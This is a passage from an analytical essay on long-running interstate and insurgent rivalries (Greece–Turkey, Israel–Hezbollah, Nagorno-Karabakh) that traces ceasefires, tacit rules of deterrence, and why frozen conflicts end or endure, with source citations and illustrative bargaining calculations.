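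The longest recent thaw began in 1999, when earthquakes struck both countries within a month and each sent rescuers to the other. That December, Greece stopped blocking Turkey's candidacy for the European Union. This gave Turkey a reason to settle, which weakened as its chances of joining faded. Greek Prime Minister George Papandreou feared the political consequences of a deal at home, and after 2009 the economic crisis made any concession look as if it had been made under financial pressure. Cyprus was another obstacle, since Greek Cypriots rejected a UN plan to reunify the island in 2004. Heraclides argues that an Aegean settlement should not have to wait for one in Cyprus, which Athens and Ankara cannot impose.

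The second thaw also followed an earthquake in Turkey, this one in February 2023. That December Mitsotakis and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan signed a declaration on friendship and good neighbourliness. It led to regular meetings and fewer confrontations in the air, but the two governments still disagree about what to negotiate. Greece wants to discuss only the boundaries of the continental shelf and economic zones, while Turkey wants to include the islands, the airspace and the other disputes. A shelf boundary is also hard to draw before both sides know where territorial waters end. Both governments already get most of the benefits of calm without a treaty, so they have little reason to accept the political damage of signing one.

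### Marine parks and missiles

Greece created marine parks in the Ionian and the southern Aegean in July 2025, over Turkish protests. Turkey responded with two of its own in August 2026. The larger covers about 21,700 square kilometres around Kastellorizo, and the smaller covers about 1,700 between the Greek islands of Lemnos and Samothrace, according to Vlădescu (2026), in *Un nou conflict Grecia-Turcia și ecologia ca pretext*. Turkey describes its parks as conservation measures. The Greek foreign ministry called them illegal wherever they extend into the high seas or Greece's continental shelf, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Greece irked by Türkiye’s marine park declaration*.

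Later that month Greece signed a €3 billion air-defence deal with Israel, according to The Irish Times' *Greece’s ties with Israel spark tensions with Turkey* (2026). In September Turkey moved commandos to Söke, opposite the Greek island of Samos. Greek media put their number at about 2,000 and described a "Turkish wall", while the Turkish defence ministry said it had approved the move in June. On 24 September the Turkish navy held a large exercise in the south-eastern Aegean. Greece's "Alexandros" exercise, held at about the same time, involved at least 70 fighter jets and night landings on small islets. Daily Sabah, a pro-government Turkish newspaper, linked Greece's new confidence to the Israeli deal. It also quoted Angelos Syrigos, an MP from Greece's ruling party, who said that Greece had twice abandoned seabed surveys for an electricity cable in 2024 after Turkish warships appeared.

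On 17 November the Greek military recorded one mock dogfight and 17 violations of its airspace, which it measures out to ten miles. Two of the four Turkish F-16s involved were armed. Six days later Turkey reserved an area south-east of Kastellorizo until 12 December for a naval survey ship, the *Çeşme*. Ta Nea's *Έξοδος του «Τσεσμέ» στην Ανατολική Μεσόγειο* (2026) notes that the ship was not looking for oil or gas, but that the area overlapped the new marine park. The Greek armed forces increased their readiness and watched. Fakti.bg's *Ankara reaffirms its position on the Aegean Sea and dialogue* reports that Turkey's National Security Council promised both dialogue and an "unyielding position". On 2 December the Greek military counted five more violations, by an unarmed helicopter and two unarmed drones.

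Most of these moves are easy to reverse, like those in earlier crises. The Israeli deal may last longer and change more. Sert and Travlos warn that two conflicts can worsen each other when the rivals in one are tied to opposite sides of the other. They have major powers in mind, but Israel is a hostile rival of Turkey and now a major arms supplier to Greece. Unlike the United States, Israel has no alliance with Turkey to protect, so it has less reason to restrain Greece in a crisis.

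## Israel and Hezbollah: tacit rules, their collapse and renewed war

Unlike Greece and Turkey, Israel and Hezbollah do not recognize each other and share no ally that wants both to survive. Hezbollah is a Shia Muslim movement that Lebanese clerics founded with Iranian help after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. It rejects Israel's right to exist, and Israel wants it disarmed. Yet for much of the time since 1993 they have fought within limits that both understood, and after a war in 2006 they avoided another for seventeen years. Those limits collapsed in September 2024, and another war began in March 2026.

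### Why Israel has not eliminated Hezbollah

Israel has one of the world's strongest air forces, while Hezbollah, which has no air force, draws its members from Lebanon's Shia, who make up perhaps a third of the population. Hezbollah runs schools and clinics, supports the families of its dead, and has held seats in parliament since 1992. An army can destroy a rocket launcher and kill its crew, but the community the crew came from remains. Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 to expel the Palestine Liberation Organization and succeeded, but its occupation of the south, which lasted until 2000, gave Hezbollah a cause and a steady supply of recruits.

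Lebanon's government has been too weak to disarm Hezbollah. The 1989 accord that ended the country's civil war required all militias to give up their weapons, but Syria, which then dominated Lebanon, let Hezbollah keep its own to fight the Israeli occupation. The Lebanese army recruits from every religious community and broke apart during the civil war, so its commanders are reluctant to fight Hezbollah and risk another split. When the government tried to close Hezbollah's private telephone network in May 2008, Hezbollah's fighters took over much of west Beirut within days, and the government gave way.

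In *Mimetic hedging*, Calculli (2025) argues that Hezbollah's political and military roles protect each other. By behaving like an ordinary party, Hezbollah gains some legitimacy and is better placed to weaken measures against its armed wing. Outsiders then find it hard to attack Hezbollah without also attacking the Lebanese state. Calculli's claim that Hezbollah has grown stronger under attack looks doubtful after its losses in 2024, but the protection between its two roles can still explain how it survived them.

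Hezbollah's weapons are also hard to destroy. *The Second Lebanon War* (Dekel, 2017) describes missiles with a range of up to 250 kilometres, drones, anti-ship weapons and underground launching sites that the group acquired or built with Iranian and Syrian support. An attacker has to find many small targets, and any it misses can fire back. Iran could replace what Israel destroyed, mostly by sending weapons overland through Syria.

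### The understandings of 1993 and 1996

In July 1993 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon for a week. *Civilian Pawns*, Hiltermann's report for Human Rights Watch, estimates that the attack killed some 120 Lebanese civilians and temporarily displaced about 300,000 people. Hezbollah's rockets killed two civilians in Israel. The United States then brokered a ceasefire with an unwritten understanding that neither side would attack civilians, though Hezbollah could go on attacking Israeli soldiers in the strip of Lebanon that Israel occupied.

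Each side added a condition. Israel would not fire on villages beyond the strip unless Hezbollah fired rockets into Israel, and Hezbollah would not fire rockets into Israel unless Israel or its Lebanese allies attacked civilians. In effect, each held the other's civilians hostage. But the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, reportedly also claimed the right to strike beyond the strip if Hezbollah attacked first inside it, and Hezbollah regularly attacked there. The rule was so unclear that both sides could claim to be retaliating. Hiltermann counts at least thirty attacks on civilian areas between the summer of 1993 and April 1996.

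Israel launched a larger bombardment that April, and its shells killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in a United Nations compound at Qana. The agreement that followed, PA-X's *Israel-Lebanon Ceasefire Understanding* (1996), put the rules in writing. Armed groups in Lebanon would not attack Israel with any weapon, and Israel and its allies would not fire at civilians or civilian targets in Lebanon. The agreement also set up a monitoring group of American, French, Syrian, Lebanese and Israeli representatives to hear complaints. A side that believed the other had broken the rules could now complain before retaliating. Hezbollah was not a party to the agreement, but Syria controlled enough of Lebanon to answer for the group.

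Many Israeli officials expected more attacks once Israel left southern Lebanon in May 2000. Sobelman (2004) found in *New Rules of the Game* that the border was much quieter than they had predicted. Hezbollah mostly limited itself to the Shebaa Farms, a small area that Israel captured from Syria in 1967 and Lebanon claims. On 12 July 2006, however, its fighters crossed the border elsewhere, killed three Israeli soldiers and seized two others. Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, expected to trade them for prisoners, as he had done with earlier captives, but Israel went to war.

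The Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv (INSS 2017) concludes that neither side intended the war. Nasrallah said soon afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to war. Neither side had made clear which attacks it would tolerate, so he had to guess from Israel's past reactions.

### Threats made in public

*Learning to Deter* (Sobelman, 2017) examines why Israel and Hezbollah, who stumbled into war in 2006, avoided another for the next ten years. It compares their behaviour before and after the war and concludes that both sides learned to communicate what they could do and what would make them do it. Sobelman's short version of the study, *Deterrence Has Kept Hezbollah and Israel At Bay for 10 Years* (The National Interest, 2016), explains that Hezbollah had kept quiet about its weapons before the war but afterwards decided that they could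 deter Israel only if Israel knew about them.

In October 2008 Gadi Eisenkot, the head of Israel's northern command, threatened disproportionate force against any village that fired on Israel. He named the policy after the Dahiya, Hezbollah's stronghold in the southern suburbs of Beirut, which Israel had bombed heavily in 2006. Nasrallah replied with "equations", threats to match each Israeli attack with a Hezbollah one. If Israel destroyed a building in the Dahiya, Hezbollah would destroy buildings in Tel Aviv. He made similar threats about airports, ports, refineries and power plants, and in 2012 he claimed that Hezbollah's missiles were already aimed at specific targets.

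Such threats deter by making retaliation predictable. They also leave room to stop, because a response that matches the previous attack gives the other side no new reason to escalate. Another reason for the calm, according to a 2014 monograph by Samaan, was that neither side could be sure a first strike would destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

Two exchanges show how the limits worked. In January 2015 Israel killed several Hezbollah members and an Iranian general in Syria. Ten days later Hezbollah killed two Israeli soldiers near the Shebaa Farms. Israel shelled southern Lebanon, and the fighting stopped. In September 2019 Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles at an Israeli army vehicle without hurting anyone. Israeli soldiers then staged a helicopter evacuation with fake casualties, apparently so that Hezbollah would think it had taken revenge. The exchange ended the same day.

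The quiet may have had causes other than deterrence. Hezbollah had to recover from the 2006 war and later had thousands of fighters in Syria's civil war. Israel was busy in Gaza, and Iran wanted to keep Hezbollah in reserve in case anyone attacked its nuclear programme. Sobelman acknowledges all of these. Henkin (2014) goes further in *And What If We Did Not Deter Hizbollah?*, arguing that Lebanese and international politics can explain most of what Hezbollah did before and after the war. It is hard to separate these causes by comparing two periods, because several of them changed along with the threats. The exchanges of 2015 and 2019 are better evidence for Sobelman's argument, since distraction alone would not explain why each side chose a limited reply.

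### Mowing the grass

Israel has used a different approach against armed groups in Gaza. Inbar and Shamir's *Mowing the Grass* (2013) describes a strategy for a conflict that Israel expects neither to win nor to settle. Israel tolerates a good deal of hostile fire, then launches a large operation to destroy weapons, kill commanders and, it hopes, frighten the group into a period of quiet. The name compares this to cutting grass, which grows back. Inbar and Shamir argue that this is a realistic response to an enemy that cannot be forced to give up its aims. The strategy fits the bargaining model in which even a temporary victory can be worth having if the war does little damage to the winner.

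The frequency of the operations matters a great deal. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an organization adds 10,000 rockets a year and each operation destroys half its stock. With an operation every five years, the stock would eventually cycle between 50,000 just after an operation and 100,000 just before the next. With an operation every two years, it would peak at only 40,000. If the operations stopped for seventeen years, the organization would add 170,000 rockets.

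After 2006 Israel left most of Hezbollah's arsenal in Lebanon alone, and by common estimates the arsenal grew from about 15,000 rockets to well over 100,000 by 2023. Israel attacked Iranian weapons shipments and bases in Syria hundreds of times. INSS's *Asymmetric Deterrence Between Israel and the Shiite Axis Led by Iran*, Orna Mizrahi's review of a 2025 book by Sobelman, contrasts Syria, where Iran never managed to impose rules on Israel, with Lebanon, where the rules let Hezbollah build up its forces without interference. On this account, the deterrence that Sobelman describes kept Israel from "mowing the grass" in Lebanon, meaning periodic limited operations to weaken Hezbollah. Hezbollah's growing arsenal then made such an operation more dangerous every year.

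### The limits fail

Hezbollah began firing at Israeli positions on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. Hamas had not told Hezbollah when it would attack. INSS's *The Development of Hezbollah's Deterrence Strategy Toward Israel*, published in July 2023, had described Hezbollah as stronger than before but still anxious to avoid a full-scale war. Hezbollah's conduct in the eleven months after it began firing mostly fits this description. Israel and Hezbollah fired at each other almost daily, but usually near the border and at military targets. Even so, some 60,000 people in northern Israel and around 100,000 in southern Lebanon had to leave their homes.

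During 2024 Israel went beyond the limits in Nasrallah's equations, and his responses fell short of what he had threatened. In January it killed a Hamas leader in the Dahiya, and Hezbollah fired at an air-surveillance base in northern Israel. In July it killed Fuad Shukr, one of Hezbollah's top commanders, in the same suburb. Hezbollah waited almost four weeks, then launched rockets and drones at military targets, including an intelligence base near Tel Aviv, and announced that this completed its response. Nasrallah had good reason to hold back, because destroying buildings in Tel Aviv would probably have started the war he wanted to avoid, but Israel could reasonably conclude that he would keep doing so.

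On 17 and 18 September thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios exploded. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the devices and sold them to the group through front companies. Over the following days Israeli aircraft destroyed many of Hezbollah's launchers and killed much of its senior command, and on 27 September they killed Nasrallah in his underground headquarters. Israeli troops invaded southern Lebanon a few days later.

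The Israeli military had once estimated that a war would close the country's main airport and seaports from the first day. Hezbollah did fire at the Tel Aviv area, but it never came close to shutting down the airport or the ports. Israel had infiltrated Hezbollah's communications and knew where many of its weapons and commanders were. It could now destroy much of Hezbollah's ability to retaliate before Hezbollah used it, so the condition that Samaan had identified no longer held.

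*Rules of the Game in Asymmetric Conflicts* (Sobelman, 2025) attributes the success of tacit rules largely to the "balance of vulnerability". For them to last, the weaker side must protect its own forces while keeping its opponent vulnerable. The collapse in 2024 fits this theory well. But Hezbollah's weakness became obvious only after Israel's attack, and Nasrallah himself evidently misjudged the balance, so the theory would have been hard to use as a warning.

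Lebanon's health ministry counted just over 4,000 deaths between October 2023 and the ceasefire in November 2024, most of them after mid-September 2024. Its figures do not separate fighters from civilians. Israeli authorities counted 45 civilians and at least 73 soldiers killed.

### From one ceasefire to the next

The ceasefire of 27 November 2024 barred Hezbollah and other armed groups from attacking Israel, and Israel from offensive operations in Lebanon. Only Lebanon's official forces could carry weapons in the south. But the agreement preserved each country's right to self-defence, as Israel National News' *US seeks southern Lebanon ceasefire in exchange for greater pressure on Hezbollah* (2026) notes. Israel treated this as permission to attack whenever it saw Hezbollah rebuilding. ICGS, an Israeli research centre, describes these attacks as an attempt to create new rules. Israel attacked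 every few days to keep Hezbollah weak, and for more than a year Hezbollah hardly responded.

Israel also kept troops at five points inside Lebanon. In August 2025 the Lebanese cabinet told the army to plan for Hezbollah's disarmament by the end of the year. When the army's commander came to present the plan in September, all five Shia ministers walked out. The remaining ministers welcomed the plan but did not vote on it or set a timetable.

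In early March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, six rockets ended the arrangement. The Lebanese journalist Lara al-Hashem (2026) writes that they came from southern Lebanon and that Israel had until then remained free to strike. On 2 March Israel began heavy air attacks, and its troops later occupied dozens of towns. The Lebanese government said more than a million people had been displaced.

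A ten-day truce took effect on the night of 16–17 April. By then the fighting had killed over 2,000 people, according to ECNS, a Chinese news service. Israel kept a ten-kilometre-deep zone inside Lebanon. The truce text in Jewish Virtual Library's *Ten Day Cessation of Hostilities to Enable Peace Negotiations* again preserved Israel's right to defend itself and required Lebanon to restrain Hezbollah. The two governments extended the truce several times while they negotiated.

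On 26 June Israel and Lebanon signed a US-mediated framework agreement that provided for a gradual Israeli withdrawal. But Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israeli troops would stay in a buffer zone until Hezbollah had disarmed and moved north of the Litani River, the Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported. Israel did hand one town over to the Lebanese army. In August Hezbollah's new leader, Naim Qassem, rejected the framework again.

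This is a commitment problem combined with an occupation. Each side wants the other to act first, because Hezbollah would have no means of making Israel leave once it disarmed, and Israel would lose its main means of making Hezbollah disarm once it left. Hezbollah still accepts the 2024 agreement, which required less of it. People familiar with its position told al-Hashem that the earlier agreement had the Lebanese government's approval and a basis in a UN resolution, while the June framework had neither.

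The arrangement also lacks the kind of guarantor that the 1996 one had. Syria could pressure Hezbollah at the time because it had troops in Lebanon and controlled the supply route from Iran. Those troops left in 2005, and the Syrian government that had supported Hezbollah fell in December 2024. Iran now has the most influence over Hezbollah, but it has not signed anything. Israel National News reported in November that Washington was seeking another ceasefire in southern Lebanon, partly to protect its talks with Iran.

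The attacks have continued. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 4,390 deaths between 2 March and 12 October, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail ordusu ateşkese rağmen Lübnan'ın güneyine saldırılarını sürdürdü*. If this figure is comparable with the one for April, roughly half of the deaths were recorded after the truce began, although some of those people may have been killed earlier and found later. On 26 November Israeli aircraft and artillery hit several places in the south. Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026) reports two more air strikes on 30 November.

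### What seventeen years of deterrence achieved

On one view, deterrence worked for seventeen years and then failed. Mizrahi argues more harshly that the quiet gave Hezbollah time to arm, and concludes that Israel must never again let an enemy rebuild on its border, even if that reduces stability. The death tolls in Lebanon seem to support her.

| Fighting | Killed in Lebanon | Displaced in Lebanon | Source |
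|---|---|---|---|
| July 1993 | About 120 civilians | About 300,000 | Hiltermann |
| July–August 2006 | At least 1,109 | About 1 million | Human Rights Watch |
| October 2023–November 2024 | Just over 4,000 | Over 1 million | Lebanese authorities |
| March–October 2026 | At least 4,390 | Over 1 million | Lebanese authorities, cited by Anadolu Ajansı |

In Israel, by contrast, the death toll fell from about 160 in the war of 2006 to about 120 in the fighting of 2023–24, although Hezbollah had several times as many rockets by then. The buildup did not cause the destruction in Israel that both sides had predicted. It probably contributed to the destruction in Lebanon, because there were many more weapons for Israel to bomb, many of them in or near villages. But the Hamas attack had also made Israelis much less willing to live with an armed enemy across the border, which might have led to heavy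 bombardment even if Hezbollah had been weaker.

Regular operations in Lebanon after 2006 would also have killed people, and four wars on the scale of 2006 would have killed more people there than the fighting of 2023–24 did. Smaller operations might have kept Hezbollah weak with far fewer deaths, but Israel could not have counted on keeping them small, since neither side had intended the 2006 war. The policy Mizrahi recommends has also been partly tested. From November 2024 Israel attacked Hezbollah's attempts to rebuild, and fifteen months later it was fighting a larger war. Constant attacks did not prevent that war, although the conflict with Iran also helped to cause it.

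### Broken or only weakened

By late 2025 many analysts thought Hezbollah was close to finished as a military force. Small Wars Journal's *The Sanctuary-Vulnerability Tradeoff* (2025) describes a severe decline within eighteen months. Hezbollah had lost its leader, much of its arsenal and its supply route through Syria. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Hezbollah stayed out, although deterring such an attack was one of the main reasons Iran had armed it.

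The 2026 war makes it hard to call Hezbollah broken. The Israeli military said it struck more than 380 Hezbollah targets, including launchers and headquarters, in the last day before the April truce. Outsiders cannot check that number, but it suggests Israel thought Hezbollah still had considerable military capacity. Hezbollah was still firing rockets into Israel in the final hours, injuring three people. Like the Colombian insurgents who outlived their founders, it replaced its dead leaders and kept fighting.

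Hezbollah's position in Lebanon has weakened more clearly. In March 2026 the government rejected all military action outside the state's control and ordered its forces to arrest anyone who fired rockets. No Lebanese government would have dared to do this ten years earlier. But the government has struggled to enforce the order, and Hezbollah can still obstruct an agreement the government has signed. Whether Hezbollah recovers probably depends less on how many launchers it has left than on whether Iran can still pay and supply it, and whether Lebanon's Shia still believe it protects them.

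## Nagorno-Karabakh: a frozen conflict that ended by force

The Armenian government of Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan, lasted for almost thirty years, then surrendered within a day in September 2023. It had once looked more secure than Hezbollah, which kept fighting after Israel had killed its leader and destroyed much of its arsenal. The Karabakh government had won its war and had its own army, and its patron, Armenia, had a defence treaty with Russia.

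### A ceasefire without a settlement

In Soviet times Nagorno-Karabakh was an autonomous region of Azerbaijan with an Armenian majority. Its assembly asked to join Armenia in 1988, and the violence that followed grew into a war between two independent states after 1991. Davis estimates in *The interstate armed conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan* that about 30,000 people died and a million lost their homes. When Russia brokered a ceasefire in 1994, the Armenians controlled most of Karabakh and much of the Azerbaijani land around it, which they kept as a buffer. No member of the United Nations, including Armenia, recognized the Karabakh government.

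The two armies faced each other along a line of contact about 200 kilometres long. Unlike the Koreas, they had no demilitarized zone between them, and in places their trenches were within shouting distance. A handful of international observers visited from time to time, but there were no peacekeepers. Soldiers died there every year, but the line did not move until 2016.

In the 1990s Azerbaijan was too poor and disorganized to try again to retake the land it had lost. Its army would have had to attack uphill, through minefields, and Azerbaijan could not be sure that Russia, which had a military base in Armenia, would stay out. The Armenians already held the land they wanted, and taking more would not have made Azerbaijan accept the loss.

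France, Russia and the United States led the peace talks. In 2007 they proposed that the Armenians return the surrounding districts, while Karabakh kept its self-government and a road to Armenia until a later vote on its status. The two sides accepted parts of this but never agreed on the withdrawal or the vote. Returning the districts would have meant giving up the Armenians' main bargaining chip and their best defence against attack. Compromise was also politically dangerous in Armenia, whose first president had lost office in 1998 after arguing for it.

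Several scholars tried to explain why the stalemate lasted. Broers (2015), in *From “frozen conflict” to enduring rivalry*, classed the conflict as an enduring rivalry and tentatively gave more weight to the rivals than to outside powers. Smetana and Ludvík (2018), in *Between war and peace*, drew on a colleague's research to argue that Moscow kept both negotiations and fighting from going far enough to end the conflict. *Nagorno-Karabakh* (2019), published a year before the violent change came, looked for the conditions that had prevented both peaceful and violent change.

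### How the balance shifted

A pipeline from Azerbaijan's oil fields to the Turkish coast opened in 2006, and Azerbaijan spent part of the new income on weapons. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, estimates that Azerbaijan imported 8.2 times as many major arms as Armenia between 2011 and 2020. In 2020 Azerbaijan's military budget was $2,238 million and Armenia's was $634 million. Armenia's budget was 4.9 percent of its economic output, slightly less than Azerbaijan's 5.4 percent, and Armenia would have had to spend about 17 percent to match Azerbaijan's budget.

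Russia armed both sides. It supplied 94 percent of Armenia's major arms in that decade and 60 percent of Azerbaijan's, but Azerbaijan imported so many more that Russia sold it about five times as many as it sold Armenia, its own ally. Armenia often got a discount, while Azerbaijan reportedly paid full price. Russia may have thought that supplying both would give it influence over both, but its sales helped upset the balance it was supposed to manage.

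Israel provided 69 percent of Azerbaijan's arms imports between 2016 and 2020. These included loitering munitions, which circle over an area until an operator finds a target, then crash into it. Turkey's share over the decade was only 2.9 percent, but it delivered at least five armed drones shortly before the 2020 war. Drones weakened the Armenians' main advantage, their trenches on high ground, which gave little protection against attack from above.

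The side that was gaining strength attacked, so this was not a preventive war, but the bargaining model can still explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Azerbaijan's losses in a war would equal 30 percent of the disputed territory's value. With a 20 percent chance of winning, it would do better to accept the ceasefire line, even though that gave it none of the territory. With a 70 percent chance, war would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the territory, and Azerbaijan would fight unless the Armenians offered at least that much. The Armenians would have had to offer more every few years as Azerbaijan grew stronger, but they kept almost everything. They may also have misjudged the odds, since they had won their last full-scale war.

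### Four days in 2016, forty-four in 2020

On 1 April 2016 the heaviest fighting since the ceasefire broke out along the line of contact. Azerbaijan captured two heights and between 8 and 20 square kilometres before Russia helped stop the fighting four days later. Each side lost dozens of soldiers, and its opponent claimed the number was higher. Both governments had some reason to feel encouraged. Azerbaijan had shown that it could move the line, although only slightly, and the Armenians had kept nearly all their land against a better-armed enemy.

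The line was calmer in 2018 and 2019. In July 2020 a clash on the international border, well north of Karabakh, killed at least 16 people. A large war began on 27 September, and most observers believe Azerbaijan planned and started it. Three ceasefires in October failed almost at once. Turkey openly backed Azerbaijan but denied accusations by Armenia, France and Russia that it had sent Syrian fighters. In early November Azerbaijani troops took Shusha, a town on the heights above Karabakh's capital, and the Armenian leaders concluded that they had to accept terms.

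Under the agreement of 9 November, Azerbaijan kept about a third of Karabakh and regained all the surrounding districts. Russia sent 1,960 peacekeepers to protect the rest of Karabakh and the one road linking it to Armenia. Their mandate ran for five years and would renew automatically unless one of the parties objected. Estimates of the war's dead range from about 5,700 to more than 7,100. Davis, writing soon afterwards, thought a new stalemate was likely, and the one that followed lasted less than three years.

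The war showed that Russia's protection had never clearly covered Karabakh. Its treaty obligations applied to Armenia, and President Putin said during the war that the fighting was not on Armenian territory. Russia had not yet launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so a lack of troops probably does not explain why it did not intervene. It had good relations with Azerbaijan to protect, and the ceasefire gave it a military presence in Karabakh that it had previously lacked.

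### September 2023

By 2022 Russia was also less able to act. Most of its army was in Ukraine, and Western sanctions had made Russia more dependent on trade through Turkey and Azerbaijan. In September that year Azerbaijan attacked positions inside Armenia itself, and about 300 people died in two days. Armenia asked the Russian-led alliance for help, but the alliance sent only a fact-finding mission.

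In December 2022 Azerbaijan began blocking the road to Karabakh, saying that the Armenians used it to carry weapons and smuggle minerals. Russian peacekeepers were supposed to keep the road open but did not intervene. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Armenian prime minister proposes new constitution in bid for peace with Azerbaijan* (2026), shortages of food and medicine worsened over the following months. The blockade also let Azerbaijan gauge, at little risk, how Russia would respond to a further attack.

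Karabakh was also losing Armenia's protection. Armenia had pulled its army out after the 2020 war, and in May 2023 Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan said he was ready to recognize Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan if the Armenians there got guarantees of their rights and security. When Azerbaijan attacked on 19 September, the local forces fought alone. They surrendered the next day, after about 200 soldiers had died on each side.

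More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, left for Armenia within about a week. Azerbaijan had promised to respect their rights, but few trusted the government that had just blockaded them for nine months. Many Armenians call their departure ethnic cleansing, and Azerbaijan denies that it forced anyone out. Karabakh's president signed a decree dissolving its institutions, effective 1 January 2024, and the Russian peacekeepers withdrew that year.

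### One war, three outcomes

The Karabakh government was completely eliminated. Some of its former officials still claim to represent the region from exile, but they have no army and no longer govern anyone. The Taliban rebuilt their organization across the border in Pakistan after 2001. Karabakh's Armenians can also live in neighboring Armenia, but its government wants peace with Azerbaijan and has no interest in helping them fight.

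Armenia survived the loss of Karabakh. Azerbaijani troops still hold some positions inside its borders, but Azerbaijan has not tried to conquer it. The norm against conquest that Fazal describes may help explain why. Other governments regard Armenia as a state, and the European Union sent monitors to its border after the 2022 attack. Those governments had always regarded Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan, so retaking it violated no recognized border. The norm may not have been decisive, however, because trying to conquer Armenia would also have meant a much larger war, close to Iran and to a Russian base.

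Armenia and Azerbaijan have moved towards a settlement. Their foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty in Washington on 8 August 2025, fixing its text without bringing it into force. The two countries have since begun to trade. Daily Sabah's *Armenia takes major step for peace with Azerbaijan* reports that 105,000 tonnes of goods have reached Armenia across Azerbaijani territory since November 2025. The two countries are also planning a road and railway through southern Armenia, the Trump Route for International Peace and Prosperity. Turkey, which closed its border with Armenia in 1993, says it will reopen it once there is a final treaty.

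The treaty was still unsigned in late 2026. Azerbaijan objects to the preamble of Armenia's constitution, which Papachristou (2026) traces to a Soviet-era call for Armenia and Karabakh to unite (*Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan*). In July, Azerbaijan's foreign minister repeated that Armenia had to amend the constitution first (*Baku says peace deal awaits RA Constitution changes*). By October, Azerbaijani President Ilham Aliyev was warning of a "fragile peace", while Pashinyan spoke of resolving the matter by 2031 (Azadlıq Radiosu, *Paşinyan vaxt qazanmaq üçün referendumu indiki hakimiyyət müddətinin sonuna saxlayacaq*).

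Pashinyan published a draft of a new constitution without the disputed reference on 23 November. He needs two-thirds of parliament, or 70 votes, to call a referendum on it, and his party has 64. The main opposition parties have rejected the draft as a concession to Azerbaijan. He has promised to resign if voters reject it too, and Arab News' *Armenia proposes new constitution in step toward peace with Azerbaijan* (2026) reports that his resignation would lead to early elections.

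A new preamble would make it harder for a later Armenian government to revive the claim, though that government could amend the constitution again. The more serious commitment problem is that Azerbaijan, now much the stronger of the two, could demand more after the treaty is signed, and Armenia has no comparable way to prevent that.

### How frozen conflicts end

Klosek and colleagues' dataset lists Karabakh twice, as a conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan and as one between Azerbaijan and the Karabakh government. The distinction proved useful because the two conflicts have had such different outcomes. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, the researchers built the list from existing records of wars, dropping those with fewer than 500 battle deaths. Two people then independently identified what each pair was fighting over and whether the dispute had ended by 2011.

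| Opponents | Settled peacefully | Ended by force | Withered | Still frozen in 2011 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 9 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 25 |
| A state and a breakaway authority | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 17 |
| All | 11 | 4 | 4 | 23 | 42 |

A conflict withers when another development makes the dispute unimportant, without anyone trying to settle it. Among the conflicts that had ended, force was more common against breakaway authorities. It destroyed two of them, in Chechnya and in the Tamil part of Sri Lanka, and has since destroyed a third in Karabakh.

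These numbers are too small to give reliable odds, and many of the cases are related. Nine of the 19 endings come from two wars, in Korea and in Iraq and Kuwait, because each left several pairs of opponents without a settlement. The 23 unfinished conflicts matter even more, because the final share of violent endings will be about 10 percent if none of them ends by force and 64 percent if all of them do.

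Smetana and Ludvík, who helped build the dataset, argue that "frozen" describes the unresolved dispute, while the conditions around it keep changing. In their model, relations thaw from time to time, towards either negotiation or fighting. Usually the thaw stops short of a settlement or a decisive victory, and the conflict freezes again, perhaps on different terms. Karabakh followed this pattern closely until 2023. The fighting of 2016 left things nearly as they had been, and the fighting of 2020 produced a new line and a new guarantor. The fighting of 2023 ended the conflict.

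Almost any sequence of talks and clashes would fit the model, so it describes such a history better than it predicts one. Smetana and Ludvík do not explain what causes a thaw or why most thaws fail. Their remark about Moscow was more useful as a warning. If Russia was preventing the conflict from ending by force, the conflict could end that way once Russia stopped preventing it.

Cyprus and Transnistria, a strip of Moldova along the Ukrainian border, show that a weakened patron is not enough to end a stalemate. Turkey, northern Cyprus's patron, has not weakened. It keeps tens of thousands of soldiers there, and the Greek Cypriots have no prospect of building an army that could defeat them. Transnistria looks more like Karabakh, because Russia has only a small force there and cannot easily reinforce it across Ukraine. But Moldova has not rearmed as Azerbaijan did, and it hopes to join the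 European Union, which a war would make harder. Smetana and Ludvík describe research suggesting that Transnistria's growing trade with the Union was making the conflict wither, even though the region still depended on Russia.

### The rivals that are missing

Anyone who studies the long rivalries that exist today sees only those in which neither side has yet eliminated the other. Suppose that 100 breakaway governments each face a 2 percent chance of destruction every year. After thirty years, about 55 are left. A researcher who then lists the existing breakaway governments will find 55 long stalemates and no eliminations, and may conclude that such governments are almost impossible to destroy.

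A long record of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Karabakh's government lasted 29 years after the ceasefire. With a 2 percent annual risk of destruction, it would have had a 56 percent chance of lasting that long, and with a 5 percent risk, a 23 percent chance. An observer in 2019 could not have told these risks apart from how long the government had lasted.

Historical datasets avoid part of this problem by including rivalries that have ended, but they can still miss opponents that disappeared early. If a state destroys its enemy after five years, for example, their rivalry never reaches the twenty years needed to count as enduring. The list of frozen conflicts has no minimum length, yet it leaves out Krajina, a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia. A ceasefire stopped the war there in January 1992, but in August 1995 the Croatian army overran most of Krajina in a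 few days. Serbia, Krajina's patron, did not intervene, and most of the Serb population fled.

The most fragile rivals tend to disappear first, so luck is not the only reason others survive. South Korea has American protection and a strong army of its own. In 2019 Karabakh had a similar record of survival, with a ceasefire line that had held for a quarter of a century. But its army could not hold out against Azerbaijan for long, and Russia had never promised to defend it.

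## Colombia: an insurgency that outlived its leaders and its peace accord

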